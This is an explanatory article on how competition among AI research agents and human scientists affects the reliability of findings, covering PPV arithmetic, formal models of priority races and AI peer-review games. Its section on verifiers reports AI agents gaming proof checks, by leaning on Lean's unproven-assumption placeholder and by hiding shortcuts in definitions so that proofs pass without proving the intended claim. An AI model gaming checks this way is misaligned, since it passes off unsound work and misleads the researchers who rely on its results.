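# Competition among AI research agents and the reliability of science

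## What competition and reliability mean for research agents

Research agents are AI systems that carry out steps of scientific research (proposing ideas, running experiments, analyzing data, writing papers, reviewing them) with little human direction. Most are large language models that run in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter or a literature search. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that, unlike a chatbot, an agent receives a goal, plans its own steps, starts subagents that work in parallel, and corrects some of its errors as it goes. A swarm is many research agents working at once on the same set of problems, usually able to see each other's work.

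Swarms can be very large. In September 2026, OpenAI had groups of agents work on several famous open problems in mathematics, including whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on it and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first one started.

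Scientists have long credited competition with speeding up discovery and weeding out mistakes, but they have also blamed it for causing mistakes. The same dispute now arises for AI research agents, except that the competitors may be thousands of copies of one program.

### Four forms of competition

Competition here means that one researcher's success lowers another's reward, whether that reward is credit, acceptance, rank or resources. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* adds the condition that competitors can spend something finite, such as time or money, to improve their chances. Agents have no careers to protect, so competition affects them indirectly, through the people and companies that run them, the wording of their instructions, or whatever score their training rewards.

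The most familiar form of competition is the priority race, in which most of the credit goes to whoever reports a finding first. Casadevall and Fang (2023), in *Prisoner's science*, call this convention the priority rule. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic explanation of it in 1957. Once a scientist publishes a discovery, anyone may use it, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition for having made it first. Merton argued that this recognition is both science's reward for originality and the closest a scientist comes to owning a discovery. That would explain why otherwise modest people have fought so bitterly over who was first. Merton also thought that the heavy emphasis on originality tempted some scientists into fraud and plagiarism. Laboratories that run agents also feel pressure to be first. OpenAI launched its effort after hearing rumors that others had already resolved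 two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, though it also cites a jump in its model's performance.

Where universities and funders count papers, researchers who write more tend to get the jobs and grants, even if they aren't the first to report a result. Agents can make the differences in output much larger. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave off-the-shelf agents a topic or a whole field, supplied no scientific ideas, and told them to keep making progress. On subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers within a few weeks, including 22 complete drafts, plus 8 proposals for laboratory programs. One person spending only three working days checking each item would need more than seven months to review it all. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that researchers who decline to use agents will be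 compared in hiring and promotion with people whose output is many times larger.

A leaderboard ranks entrants by a score. In a data-analysis contest, for instance, everyone gets the same dataset and the best predictions win. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes contests of this kind among independently run agents to study how rules shape research. The same selection can happen inside a single system. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, generates many candidate algorithms, keeps the ones that score highest, and uses them to produce new candidates.

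An author and a critic can also compete, when the critic is rewarded for finding a fatal flaw in the author's claim. Aletheia, a mathematics system also from Google DeepMind, pairs a proof generator with a verifier that checks each proof and sends flaws back for revision. This is arguably closer to a division of labor than to a contest, since both parts serve the same goal.

These forms of competition can occur together and alongside cooperation. The Navier–Stokes agents shared messages within their groups, and OpenAI passed useful insights between groups while it was trying to catch up with outsiders.

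### Reliability and positive predictive value

Reliability is the degree to which reported findings are true and hold up under independent checks. Human science sets a lower standard than one might expect. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite large replication projects that reproduced 36% of the tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

The usual way to reason about such figures is through positive predictive value (PPV), the share of reported positive findings that are true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derives it from three quantities. The prior is the chance that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there. The false-positive rate is the chance that a study reports an effect where there is none. Then:

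PPV = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

Ioannidis writes the prior as odds, R = prior / (1 − prior). This gives the equivalent form PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α), where 1 − β is the power and α is the false-positive rate.

If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with a prior of 0.1, a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, they get positive results for 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones. So even if every researcher follows good practice, more than a third of the 125 positive findings are false, and the PPV is 0.64.

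The same example shows how competition could push the number either way:

- Selective reporting means trying several analyses or runs and reporting only those with a favored result. If it turns a tenth of the would-be negative results into positive ones, Ioannidis's version of the formula with bias gives a PPV of about 0.39.
- Suppose instead that ten independent teams test every hypothesis honestly, and a hypothesis counts as a finding as soon as one team gets a positive result. Nearly all the true hypotheses now pass, but so do about 40% of the false ones, and the PPV falls to about 0.22.
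- Replication works in the opposite direction, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, point out. If a second independent study with the same power must also come out positive, 64 of the 80 true findings survive and only two or three of the 45 false ones, for a PPV of about 0.97.

The model is crude because it sorts hypotheses only into true and false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics also find its assumptions too pessimistic. The model fits mathematics badly because a proof isn't a significance test, but anyone can still count the share of claimed proofs that turn out to be correct and use that share for the same purpose.

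### Two opposed claims about rivalry

The case for rivalry rests partly on speed and partly on catching errors. Even *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which is largely about the harms of competition, grants that it promotes innovation, increases effort and gives scientists a reason to work on different problems. According to *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, many scientists and philosophers of science think rivals have a motive that friends lack to look for flaws in each other's work and collect better data. In the formula, a skeptical rival supplies the second study, which, if positive, raises the probability that a finding is true from 0.64 to 0.97. Ioannidis also allows that a crowded field sometimes attracts larger studies and better standards.

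The case against competition starts from incentives, since what helps a scientist's career only partly overlaps with what helps science. Ioannidis argues that findings become less likely to be true as more teams work in a field, because each team rushes to publish its most impressive positive results, and negative results become attractive mainly when they refute another team's positive result. Oyama and colleagues add that rewards for priority and novelty lead researchers to withhold what they know, so others unknowingly repeat the same work. Scientists surveyed for *The culture of scientific research* believed both that competition brings out the best in people and that it encourages them to cut corners. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have measured one harm caused by haste in protein science.

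Rivalry can lead researchers to do worse than rush their work. In the late 1800s, the paleontologists Edward Cope and Othniel Marsh competed to discover the most fossils, and damaged fossils and digging sites to undermine each other. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* describes this feud and notes that it also set off a surge of discoveries.

So the two claims can both be true. Which effect dominates probably depends on how refuting a rival compares with publishing first, both in the rewards and in the time and resources required. For agents, the second comparison currently looks worrying. Google DeepMind argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and easy to produce, while refutation outside mathematics and computer science still needs laboratories, where cells grow no faster than before.

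### How agents differ from human scientists

Evidence about human scientists may not carry over to agents, for at least three reasons.

The calculation that raised the PPV to 0.97 assumed that the second study's errors were independent of the first's, but copies of the same model share errors. If a second copy would make the same mistake on the same problem, its agreement adds nothing and the PPV stays at 0.64. Real cases fall between these two extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine language-model judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula for the effective number of independent votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent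 ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira judge that reviewing with another developer's model reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. Human reviewers caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts in controlled trials, but their errors are less likely to coincide with an AI author's.

Extra attempts are cheap for AI agents. A human team needs ten times the labor to try a question ten times, whereas an agent's operator needs a larger computing budget. That makes the ten-team calculation relevant to a single laboratory, or even to a single agent that runs an experiment ten times and reports the best run. Ten analyses of one dataset usually do less damage than ten fresh experiments, because the analyses overlap. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an AI system that screened 700 of the problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions.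 Graders assessed 200 of them and found 63 correct, but only 13 were meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries. Extra attempts can still help, since 63 correct solutions are better than none, but they become a problem when their number stays hidden or when nobody has time to grade the results.

The third difference favors agents, because every step they take can leave a record. Human researchers often can't or won't supply one. In a 2018 study, researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. An operator can keep every command an agent ran, including the failed runs that a paper leaves out. Oyama and colleagues propose rules requiring a shared record of each agent's models, settings, scores and attempts to reproduce others' results. How useful such records are depends on whether someone reads them and what they check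 for. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that automated checkers with access to execution logs caught nearly all of the failures that researchers had planted in the runs, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code.

### Verifiers, reward hacking and held-out tests

Competitions among agents often use a verifier to determine the winner. A verifier is an automatic test, grader or proof checker that determines whether a piece of work counts as successful. The strictest verifiers are in mathematics. The best known is Lean, a language in which authors write proofs as code and a computer checks every step. After producing their Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's agents needed another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it.

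Reward hacking is earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded instead of doing the task. Even Lean leaves some room for it. Lean has a placeholder for assuming a result without proof, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that threw out 19 of 44 accepted proofs from one test because they relied on it. This is easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. Shortcuts hidden in definitions, which agents in one 2026 research swarm used, are harder to spot. They change what the theorem states, so the proof is valid but doesn't prove the intended claim. Someone has to read the statement and compare it with that claim.

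A faulty verifier can also mislead without any cheating. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's own runs, agents built a program to certify bounds for a set of 289 optimization problems and reported success on 269. A later audit, also by an agent, found that the checker had accepted invalid steps. The agents repaired it and withdrew the claim, and a fresh run certified 203. Nobody showed any of the original bounds to be false, but dozens of them were no longer justified. The auditing agent had no stake in the first result, which is roughly what one wants from a critic, and that independence did not require rivalry.

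Competition makes such flaws more dangerous, because many agents searching hard for a high score are also searching for weaknesses in the scoring, even if no one intends it. One defense is a held-out test, which uses data or tasks kept from the researcher only to check a finished result. In February 2026 mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof with ten research problems that they had kept unpublished so that no model could have trained on them. Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result of any entrant, according to Google DeepMind. Once the solutions to such problems are public, later models may have trained on them, so the organizers need new ones.

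## Formal models of priority races and publication rewards

Philosophers and social scientists have built mathematical models that support each side of the dispute over whether competition is good for science. The models that favor competition are mostly about which methods researchers choose, while those that count against it are mostly about how carefully researchers then work. The two groups therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, since competition could easily improve the choice of methods in a real research community and also make its members less careful.

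### How a prize can spread researchers out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives a single chemist the better chance, so every chemist reasonably uses it. If the structure can be found only by building models, they never find it. The community would have done better if some chemists had used the less promising method.

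Kitcher then assumes that each chemist cares only about winning a prize, which goes to whoever finds the structure. Everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, so if a method has probability p(n) of succeeding with n people working on it, each of them wins with probability p(n)/n. As more chemists work on crystallography, that probability falls, until a chemist does better by switching to another method.

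In one version, a method used by n chemists succeeds with probability pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)), where pᵢ is method i's highest possible chance of success and k measures how quickly extra workers help. With N chemists in total, the community does best if (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k of them use the first method. When k is large, about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of them use it if each selfishly seeks the prize. For example, suppose there are 100 chemists, with k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3. If they all use the first method, crystallography, they succeed with probability 0.50. Prize-seekers split about 63 to 37 and succeed with probability 0.79. The ideal split, about 53 to 47, improves on that by only 0.3 percentage points.

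The result is weaker for methods that need a critical mass of workers. One chemist who switches to a neglected method can't make it viable alone, so in a large community the selfish chemists all stay with the popular one, as the high-minded chemists did. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) applied similar reasoning to the priority rule and argued that it is especially good at allocating effort for society's benefit in some situations. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, explain that Strevens compared it with a scheme that rewards scientists for how much they add to their project's chance of success. Both schemes spread scientists across projects, but the priority rule keeps more of them on the most promising one, which is closer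 to the ideal allocation in Strevens's model.

These models assume that scientists respond rationally to rewards and choose from a fixed list of projects. They also assume that each scientist knows how many others are working on each project and how a project's chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg doubted the last two assumptions and tested them by simulating 500 scientists under the scheme that rewards added chances of success. Each could see only colleagues within a certain radius. When the radius was about 24 units, enough to see everyone, most correctly worked on the harder of two projects. At a radius of 12 or less, most worked on the easier one, and below 7 nobody worked on the harder one. Disagreement about how hard the projects were had a smaller effect, putting between 1% and 12% of the 500 on the wrong project.

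Kitcher also assumes, more importantly for reliability, that when a method delivers an answer, everyone can tell whether it is correct. When discussing rival theories, Kitcher similarly assumes that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true, and calls this "very optimistic." *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's defense of the priority rule depends on strong, unstated assumptions about whether findings replicate. If those assumptions are false, the prize may go to the first person who appears to be right but isn't.

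### When the rivals are copies of one model

Some of these assumptions suit agents better than people. Agents in a swarm can read a shared message board, so they can know far more about each other's choices than Muldoon and Weisberg's short-sighted scientists do. Copies of one model will also tend to agree on how promising a project is, though they may all be wrong in the same way.

The assumption about motives fits AI agents badly. Kitcher's chemists leave the crowded method because each of them wants to win. An agent has no prize to win unless someone builds one into its instructions or training, and if one company runs all the copies, the company gets the credit whichever copy succeeds. That company doesn't need competition to spread the copies out, because it can simply assign 53 to one method and 47 to the other. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control of the scientific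 workforce, and the company comes fairly close to being one, though it lacks the monarch's unfailing ability to recognize a good theory.

If the copies choose for themselves, they may all pick the same method at once, since they reason similarly from the same information. Kitcher's chemists avoid this by switching one at a time, after seeing how many others are using each method. An operator could have the copies choose in turn, and the randomness in a model's output also helps a little.

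In Kitcher's model, p(n) rises with n only if each new worker adds some new chance of success. If twenty copies of an agent all try the same idea, as agents working in parallel on alignment research have tended to do, the last nineteen may add almost nothing. Agents built on different models by different companies would fit Kitcher's model better, because they are more likely to have different ideas and because the companies want to beat each other.

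### Two ways to spend 24 weeks

The models in the other group mostly take the choice of problem as given and describe how well people work on it. A hypothetical example shows what they have in common. Suppose a team has 24 weeks and can run either three eight-week studies, each with a power of 0.8, or eight three-week studies, each with a power of 0.3. In both cases, the prior probability that a tested hypothesis is true is 0.1 and the false-positive rate is 0.05.

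| | Three slow studies | Eight quick studies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected true findings | 3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| Expected false findings | 3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135 | 8 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.36 |
| Expected positive findings | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Both plans produce the same number of true findings, but the quick plan produces nearly three times as many false ones. A team whose income depends on positive findings should still prefer the quick plan, because it produces 60% more of them. After six weeks, the quick team also has a 14% chance of having something to publish, while the slow team hasn't finished its first study. The quick plan involves no cheating, and each individual test is as strict as before.

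With these numbers, the two plans produce the same number of true findings, which will rarely happen in practice. The statistical power a team loses by hurrying also varies a lot between fields.

### Selection for output

Researchers can end up behaving as if they had made this calculation even when they haven't. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models laboratories that never cheat and never respond to incentives. Methods that produce more papers still spread, because productive laboratories train more of the people who go on to found new laboratories.

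The model has 100 laboratories, each with a power W and an effort e between 1 and 100. Power here belongs to the whole research process, from design to interpretation. A laboratory could reach perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, so higher power brings more false positives unless the laboratory also puts in effort:

False-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

In each time step of the model, a laboratory with effort e starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e), so more effort means fewer studies. One in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals publish all positive results on new hypotheses and none of the negative ones. At the end of each step, an old laboratory closes. The model then draws ten laboratories at random, and the one with the highest accumulated payoff founds a successor, which inherits its methods with small random changes.

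Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.05. When they let power change and held effort fixed, power and the false-positive rate both climbed to 1, so that every study came out positive. They call this case unrealistic, since institutions can at least measure some aspects of power. So they held power at 0.8 and let effort change instead. Effort collapsed. Putting three levels of effort into their formulas shows why:

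| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies per 100 time steps | Positive findings | True findings | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.05 | 62.5 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 76.5 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 100 | 68 | 8.0 | 0.12 |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It also makes more true discoveries, eight in all, because a laboratory in the model can cut its effort without losing statistical power. But it also publishes sixty false discoveries, and readers cannot tell which are true.

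Replication did not prevent the collapse in effort in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even on generous terms. Journals published every replication, and each was worth half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing that finding. Replications slowly rose from 1% of all studies to about 8%. When the modelers fixed the share at 25% or even 50%, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

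To find out why, they ran a simpler version without evolution, in which half of the laboratories were careful (effort 75) and half were careless (effort 15). With enough replication, the careful laboratories could earn more on average. But the highest payoffs of all went to a few lucky careless laboratories whose false findings nobody exposed. In the full model, the top scorers started the new laboratories, so the low effort of the lucky ones spread. The pessimistic result therefore seems to depend heavily on how much of the reward goes to the top-scoring laboratories.

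Smaldino and McElreath also gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24 and showed no sign of rising, despite decades of complaints from statisticians. That fits the model, but power could also have stayed low because large samples are expensive.

In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) reached a much more hopeful conclusion by letting laboratories use theory to choose between two sets of hypotheses, one of which is more likely to be correct. Selection then restores high effort and pushes false positives down to a technical minimum, even without replication. Having the choice works better than always being given the better set, so a higher prior can't be the whole explanation. An AI agent that generates thousands of hypotheses and tests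 them all resembles Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories, while one that first uses theory to decide what to test is closer to Stewart and Plotkin's.

### Racing for the same result

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories compete for influence but never lose a finding to a faster rival. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) built their model around that risk in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. They found that rewarding priority leads a population of scientists to evolve toward using smaller samples, which makes research less reliable.

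An earlier version of the model, in Tiokhin's doctoral dissertation, shows how this happens. Scientists differ only in their sample size. A study takes a fixed start-up time plus the time needed to collect the sample. The first scientist in a group to get a statistically significant result earns a point, and the group moves on to the next question. Anyone who gets a null result has to start a new study while the others carry on. Scientists with more points have more imitators in the next generation.

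Even without rivals, a scientist can have a better chance of getting a significant result from several small studies than from one large one. If the true difference between two groups is 0.1 standard deviations, a study with 100 observations per group has a power of 0.11, and one with 300 has a power of 0.23. With no start-up time, a scientist can run three small studies in the time one large study takes, and the chance that at least one is significant is 30%, against 23% for the large study. The large study does better if every study also needs 300 units of start-up time, where one unit is the time needed to collect one observation per group. Two small studies then take 800 units and give a 21% chance, while the large one takes 600 and still gives 23%.

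Rivals add to the pressure to use small samples. Suppose the difference is 0.2 standard deviations and a scientist collects 150 observations per group, for a power of 0.41. A rival who collects only 50 per group has a power of 0.17 but can finish two studies before the first scientist finishes one, which gives the rival a 31% chance of getting a positive result first. With seven such rivals, the chance that at least one of them does so is 93%. Tiokhin simulated groups of two, four and eight competing scientists, and samples generally shrank as the groups grew. The population also produced fewer positive findings in total, because more scientists were working on each question.

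The modelers then tested reforms. Longer start-up times led to larger samples but fewer findings. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they collect data, would have the same effect because it takes time. Giving scooped scientists some reward, as a few journals now do, also led to larger samples, because the people who lose races have often collected more data.

Rewarding negative results made things worse in the model. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, an essay about the 2021 paper by one of its authors, explains that a publication earns the same reward whatever the study's power. When null results are well rewarded, the best strategy is therefore to run many small studies that mostly find nothing. If every result earned a paper, the team with 24 weeks would get eight papers from the quick plan and three from the slow one.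 The essay concludes that rewards for negative results will backfire unless someone also controls the quality of the research.

The essay also quotes a reviewer who found both of the paper's major results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model." That seems fair for the main result, since the modelers assumed that whoever finishes first has an advantage and that large samples take longer. It is less fair for the finding about negative results, which the modelers hadn't expected. In the economic model by Hill and Stein, scientists who fear being scooped likewise rush, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

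### Haste without any rival

Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, dispenses with both evolution and rivals. An honest scientist who wants as much credit as possible per unit of time has to decide how sure to be before publishing. Let p be the scientist's own estimate of the probability that the result will hold up. A higher p takes longer to reach, and certainty would take forever. Reviewers accept a sound result with probability a and an erroneous one with probability f. Then:

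Credit per unit of time = speed(p) × [p × a × credit for a sound result + (1 − p) × f × credit for an erroneous result]

The value to society follows the same formula, with social value in place of credit. Heesen assumes that sound results earn credit in proportion to their social value, while erroneous ones earn more credit than they are worth. Some evidence supports the second assumption, since researchers keep citing refuted work as if it were accurate, even after a formal retraction. Yet a false claim that a drug works can mislead other scientists and harm patients. Heesen proves from these assumptions that the scientist will never aim for a higher p than is best for society, and will aim for a lower one except in a few special cases.

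Some made-up numbers illustrate the gap between what is best for the scientist and what is best for society. Let p be the probability that a result is sound, and let speed be 1 − p², Heesen's example curve. Suppose that reviewers accept 80% of sound results and 40% of erroneous ones. A published sound result is worth 1 to both the scientist and society, while a published erroneous one is worth 0.5 to the scientist and −0.5 to society. The scientist then does best to publish at p = 0.48, whereas 0.65 would be best for society. Society's optimum is well below 1 because greater certainty takes longer to reach. If reviewers caught every error, 0.58 would be best for both. Society's figure drops because errors would no longer be published.

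The argument doesn't rely on selective reporting or on journals rejecting null results, so fixing those wouldn't solve this problem. Heesen thinks abolishing peer review wouldn't solve it either, because scientists would still have to decide what to read and cite before anyone knew which results would hold up.

The pressure in this model comes from rewarding output per unit of time, not from a race between competitors. Likewise, scientists working without competitors in Tiokhin's simulation evolved to use very small samples when starting a study required no setup. If the same holds for AI agents, stopping them from competing while still rewarding them for the number of papers they finish would leave much of the problem in place.

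The conflict between credit and reliability in Heesen's model also depends on the quality of the verifier. A proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof brings f close to zero, at least when the formal statement matches the intended claim, and the conflict then disappears. Few empirical fields have a verifier this reliable.

### Many teams on one question

Careful work by every team still doesn't settle the matter, because the number of teams has an effect of its own, as the earlier example with ten teams illustrated. Ioannidis's 2005 paper gives the general formula for n independent teams of equal power:

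PPV = R(1 − βⁿ) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − Rβⁿ)

As before, R is the prior odds, 1 − β is the power and α is the false-positive rate. The PPV falls as the number of teams, n, grows, as long as the power is higher than the false-positive rate. If 20 teams test a false hypothesis at a false-positive rate of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a prior probability of 0.1 and a power of 0.8, the PPV drops to about 0.15, compared with 0.64 for a single team. This calculation counts a hypothesis as supported if at least one team gets a positive result, even if all the others get negative ones. A priority race encourages this way of counting, since only a team with a positive result has much to gain from publishing.

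Yet someone who saw all twenty studies would rarely be wrong about the hypothesis, because about one study should come out positive if it is false and about sixteen if it is true. Readers are misled when they see only the positive study. The operator of a swarm could avoid this by keeping every run, provided that someone counts the runs before announcing a result.

Copies of the same model share errors, which changes this calculation. If twenty copies analyze the same data in nearly the same way, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 64% toward 5%, but any false positive then looks like a finding that twenty researchers have confirmed.

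### What changes when studies become cheap

Smaldino and McElreath defend formal models by arguing that an explanation which fails even in theory can't be right. The models described here pass that test by showing that rewards for speed and output can produce unreliable science without any dishonesty, and that a prize can spread researchers over rival methods. They don't show how large either effect is in a real field, because nobody has measured Kitcher's success probabilities or Heesen's speed curve for an actual group of scientists. The conclusions also depend on the models' assumptions. Muldoon and Weisberg overturned one by restricting what scientists can see, and Stewart and Plotkin overturned another by adding theory.

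Cheap agents would change several of the assumptions, most obviously the time needed to start a study. An agent can read the background literature, write the code and begin an experiment far sooner than a human team, and it can face thousands of rivals instead of seven. In Tiokhin's model, both changes favor smaller samples. An operator or a journal could deliberately make starting a study harder again, for example by limiting how many an agent may start.

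Care would cause less delay, at least in experiments that run entirely on computers. An operator can run a hundred repetitions in parallel, so a larger sample costs more money but takes hardly any more time, and a careful operator need not finish second. The trade-off returns if the budget is fixed. If the 24 weeks are treated as 24 units of computing budget, the quick plan still yields 60% more positive findings.

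Replication would also get cheaper. AI agents, preferably built on a different model from the original author's, could plausibly replicate every published computational study several times. Smaldino and McElreath dismissed replicating all published studies that often as implausible, and for human laboratories it is.

Selection among AI agents could favor careful or careless methods, depending on how developers define success. It could also act faster than it does among laboratories, because developers can copy a successful agent exactly within minutes, whereas a laboratory's habits take years to spread through its students. Developers who run a thousand copies of each method and compare the average results may favor careful methods, since careful laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simpler model did better on average once replication was common enough. Keeping only the best-scoring run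 rewards luck, and the luckiest laboratories in that model were careless.

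## A formal model of AI authors and AI reviewers

In Heesen's model, reviewers catch the same share of errors however many papers they receive, and in Smaldino and McElreath's, journals never change their standards. AI agents put both assumptions in doubt by making papers easier to produce. Reviewers with more to read may check less of it, and they can now have an AI review papers for them. Several models published in 2026 therefore let reviewing change along with research.

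### When claims outrun checking

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, start from what they call verification pressure:

Verification pressure = (claims per year × cost of checking one claim) / yearly checking capacity

Checking time here means the total time needed to settle the matter. A one-hour check that produces only a tenth of the evidence needed counts as ten hours.

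At a pressure of 1 or less, reviewers can check everything. Above 1, they check a share q = 1/pressure of the papers and judge the rest by appearances, such as benchmark scores or technical-looking prose. The correlation between a paper's review score and its true value is then 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r), where r is the variance of the errors in those quick judgments divided by the variance in the papers' true value. When r is 5, the correlation is 0.67 at a pressure of 2, where reviewers check half the papers. If agents then increase the number of claims fivefold and review capacity stays the same, reviewers check a tenth of the papers and the correlation falls to about 0.44.

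Authors respond to this by dividing their effort between making a claim true and making it look good. Effort on appearances returns (1 − q)g, where q is the share of papers that reviewers check and g is the return in an unchecked paper. If this exceeds the return on the first bit of effort put into truth, a rational author puts no effort into truth. Suppose that first bit returns 1 and g is 1.25. When reviewers check half the papers, effort on appearances returns only 0.63, so authors still put some effort into truth. When reviewers check a tenth, it returns 1.13, and authors put all their effort into appearances.

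That condition does not depend on the noise ratio r, so a venue can cross the threshold while its scores still look trustworthy. With r at 0.1, the correlation is 0.96 even if reviewers check only a tenth of the papers. You and colleagues conclude that a venue's prestige reflects low pressure in the past and does not protect it against a surge in AI-written claims.

In this model, reviewers check as much as they can. Real reviewers also decide how hard to work, and You and colleagues acknowledge that they left out strategic reviewers.

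### The choices and what they pay

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, built a game in which authors and reviewers each choose how to work. Authors can do acceptance-oriented work, which they plan around what reviewers tend to reward, or exploratory work, whose recognition is less certain. Reviewers can assess a paper carefully, or with less effort by relying on signals such as polish, a familiar structure or an automated score. Humans and AI agents can make any of these choices, and acceptance-oriented work isn't wrong by definition.

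Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work and y the share of reviews that are cheap. An author who chooses acceptance-oriented over exploratory work gains

D_A = α + βy

Here α is the gain when every review is careful: the production costs the author saves, plus or minus the value of any difference in the chance of acceptance. β is how much the gain changes when reviewing goes from all careful to all cheap, and it is positive if cheap reviewing improves the relative chances of acceptance-oriented papers.

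A reviewer who chooses cheap over careful assessment gains

D_R = γ + κx

γ is the gain when every author does exploratory work: the time saved, minus whatever the reviewer personally values about getting the judgment right and any other cost of reviewing cheaply. κ is the amount by which the gain grows as acceptance-oriented work spreads. It is positive if such work brings in more papers, or papers that take longer to check.

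When β and κ are both positive, authors and reviewers push each other toward shortcuts, even if nobody wants this outcome. Low-effort reviews make acceptance-oriented work more rewarding, so more authors take it up. This increases the reviewers' load, which makes the time saved by a low-effort review more tempting.

### An illustrative case

Liu and colleagues work through an example in which an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. An acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.1 to produce and an exploratory one 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and cheap reviewers do the reverse. The author's expected payoff per submission is then:

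| | All reviews careful | All reviews cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented work | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory work | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
| Gain from acceptance-oriented work | −0.10 | +0.30 |

In the example, D_A = −0.1 + 0.4y for authors, which is positive when more than a quarter of reviews are low-effort. For reviewers, D_R = −0.2 + 0.4x, which is positive when more than half of authors are acceptance-oriented.

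Authors switch before reviewers do because acceptance-oriented papers also cost less to produce than exploratory ones. If both cost the same, authors would switch at one half, as reviewers do. With the model's costs, the slide can begin while three quarters of reviews are still careful. If agents cut the cost of an acceptance-oriented paper to 0.02 and left exploratory work at 0.2, the authors' threshold would fall to 5%, and the slide could begin while 95% of reviews were still careful.

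If everyone takes the shortcut, 65% of submissions are still accepted, but the accepted papers are worth less. Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented one 0.6, so the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. This 40% loss would not show up in publication counts. But it depends on the assumed 0.6. When the modelers raised that figure to 1.2, authors and reviewers behaved exactly as before and the value rose to 0.78. The model explains how shortcuts could take over, but whether the resulting papers are worse still has to be measured.

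### Why the same rules allow two outcomes

A community with few acceptance-oriented authors and few low-effort reviews tends to stay that way, because exploratory work and careful reviewing are both rewarded. A community where most authors and reviewers already take shortcuts also tends to persist. An author who returns to exploratory work there gets low-effort reviews, and a reviewer who returns to careful checking has a heavy workload for little reward. The two communities have the same rules and payoffs and differ only in how common shortcuts were at the start.

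The outcome is harder to predict from starting points between these two. In the model, people copy what works, so each practice spreads at a rate that depends on its payoff advantage. Suppose 30% of authors do acceptance-oriented work and 40% of reviews are low-effort. Authors then shift toward acceptance-oriented work while reviewers shift back to careful reviewing, and the first group to cross its threshold causes the other to follow. Under Liu and colleagues' equations, this community recovers if reviewers adapt four times as fast as authors and declines if they adapt a quarter as fast.

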